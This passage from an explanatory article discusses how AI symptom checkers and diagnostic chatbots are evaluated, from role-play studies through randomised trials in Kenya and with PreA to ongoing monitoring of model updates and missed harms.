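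The study's definition of an optimal decision included following guidelines, which favored an AI built partly from them. The guidelines may well be right, but the study didn't follow up the patients to see whether those who missed a test did any worse. The doctors had an advantage too, since they heard things in the video visit that the AI didn't have, and the reviewers judged both sides using the whole transcript. The doctors did better when a patient's story changed or when the diagnosis depended on seeing something, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. They were also better at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department.

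### What the randomised trials have tested

Only a randomised trial can show whether patients are better off with the software, because without randomisation the people who use it may differ from those who don't. Two large trials have reported results, but neither compared a symptom checker with a doctor.

ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* (2026) describes a trial with over 9,600 patients at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, in which AI advised clinicians during consultations rather than replacing them. The clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but the researchers could not show any short-term improvement in patients' health. Many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may help too few of them to measurably change the average. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that higher diagnosis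 scores mean healthier patients.

The other trial tested PreA, a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report for the doctor. Basu, in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, attributes the work to Tao, Zhou and colleagues. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, with help from staff, or not at all. Patients who used it alone had 28.7% shorter consultations, averaging just over three minutes. Shorter consultations matter in a crowded hospital, but they are good for patients only if doctors still reach the right diagnosis.

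A more relevant trial is under way. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in February that Google would compare its conversational AI with standard practice among patients of Included Health, an American online care provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described the study as "ongoing". No results seem to have been published yet.

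A trial could randomly assign members of the public with new symptoms to either a symptom checker or a prompt appointment, with a doctor available to anyone who still wants one. The main outcomes might be the delay before a serious illness is treated and the number of unnecessary visits. Follow-up would have to include people who stayed at home, because the software may have wrongly reassured them.

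### From role-play to monitoring

Each kind of study answers a different question, and a good result at one stage is mainly a reason to pay for the next.

| Stage | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Role-play with trained actors | Who diagnoses better when both have to find the same facts? |
| Lay people with written scenarios | Can ordinary users get the right answer from the software, and do they recognise it? |
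| Observation of real patients | Does the software cope with genuine complaints under supervision, and do later findings support its diagnoses? |
| Randomised trial | Are patients better off with the software than with the usual care? |
| Monitoring in use | How often do rare harms occur, and do updates introduce new ones? |

Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues call tests with vignettes, or with patients already at a clinic, "bench testing". They consider these useful for developing a product but no substitute for a confirmatory study like the final trials of a new drug. Google has tested AMIE in a similar order, first with actors, then at a single clinic and then in a nationwide trial. That sequence omits the second stage in the table, which is cheap, puts nobody at risk and, in the Oxford study, revealed a problem that testing the models alone had not.

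The earlier stages remain useful after a trial. If patients given the software do worse, the trial alone won't show whether the software asked poor questions, drew the wrong conclusions or gave good advice that people ignored. Role-play can distinguish poor questions from wrong conclusions, and a study with lay users can test whether people ignore good advice.

Monitoring has to continue because the software changes. Brodeur and colleagues replaced the model behind AMIE halfway through their study to make it faster, and a company may update a public chatbot far more often. One safeguard is to keep a file of past failures and run every new version on it. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* describes a test like this on real cases reported to regulators because the patient received the wrong triage. The checker gave the right advice in 91%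 of them and safe advice in 94%. These results can't show that the checker is better than whoever originally handled the cases, because the file contained only their failures.

Reports to regulators also leave out mistakes that nobody notices. A company could look for these by contacting a random sample of users a few weeks later, including those advised to stay at home. A company with a popular symptom checker could reach 62,000 episodes far more easily than a research team could, but it would have to find out what happened to its users. In the SymptomAI study, fewer than one participant in eleven reported a diagnosis.
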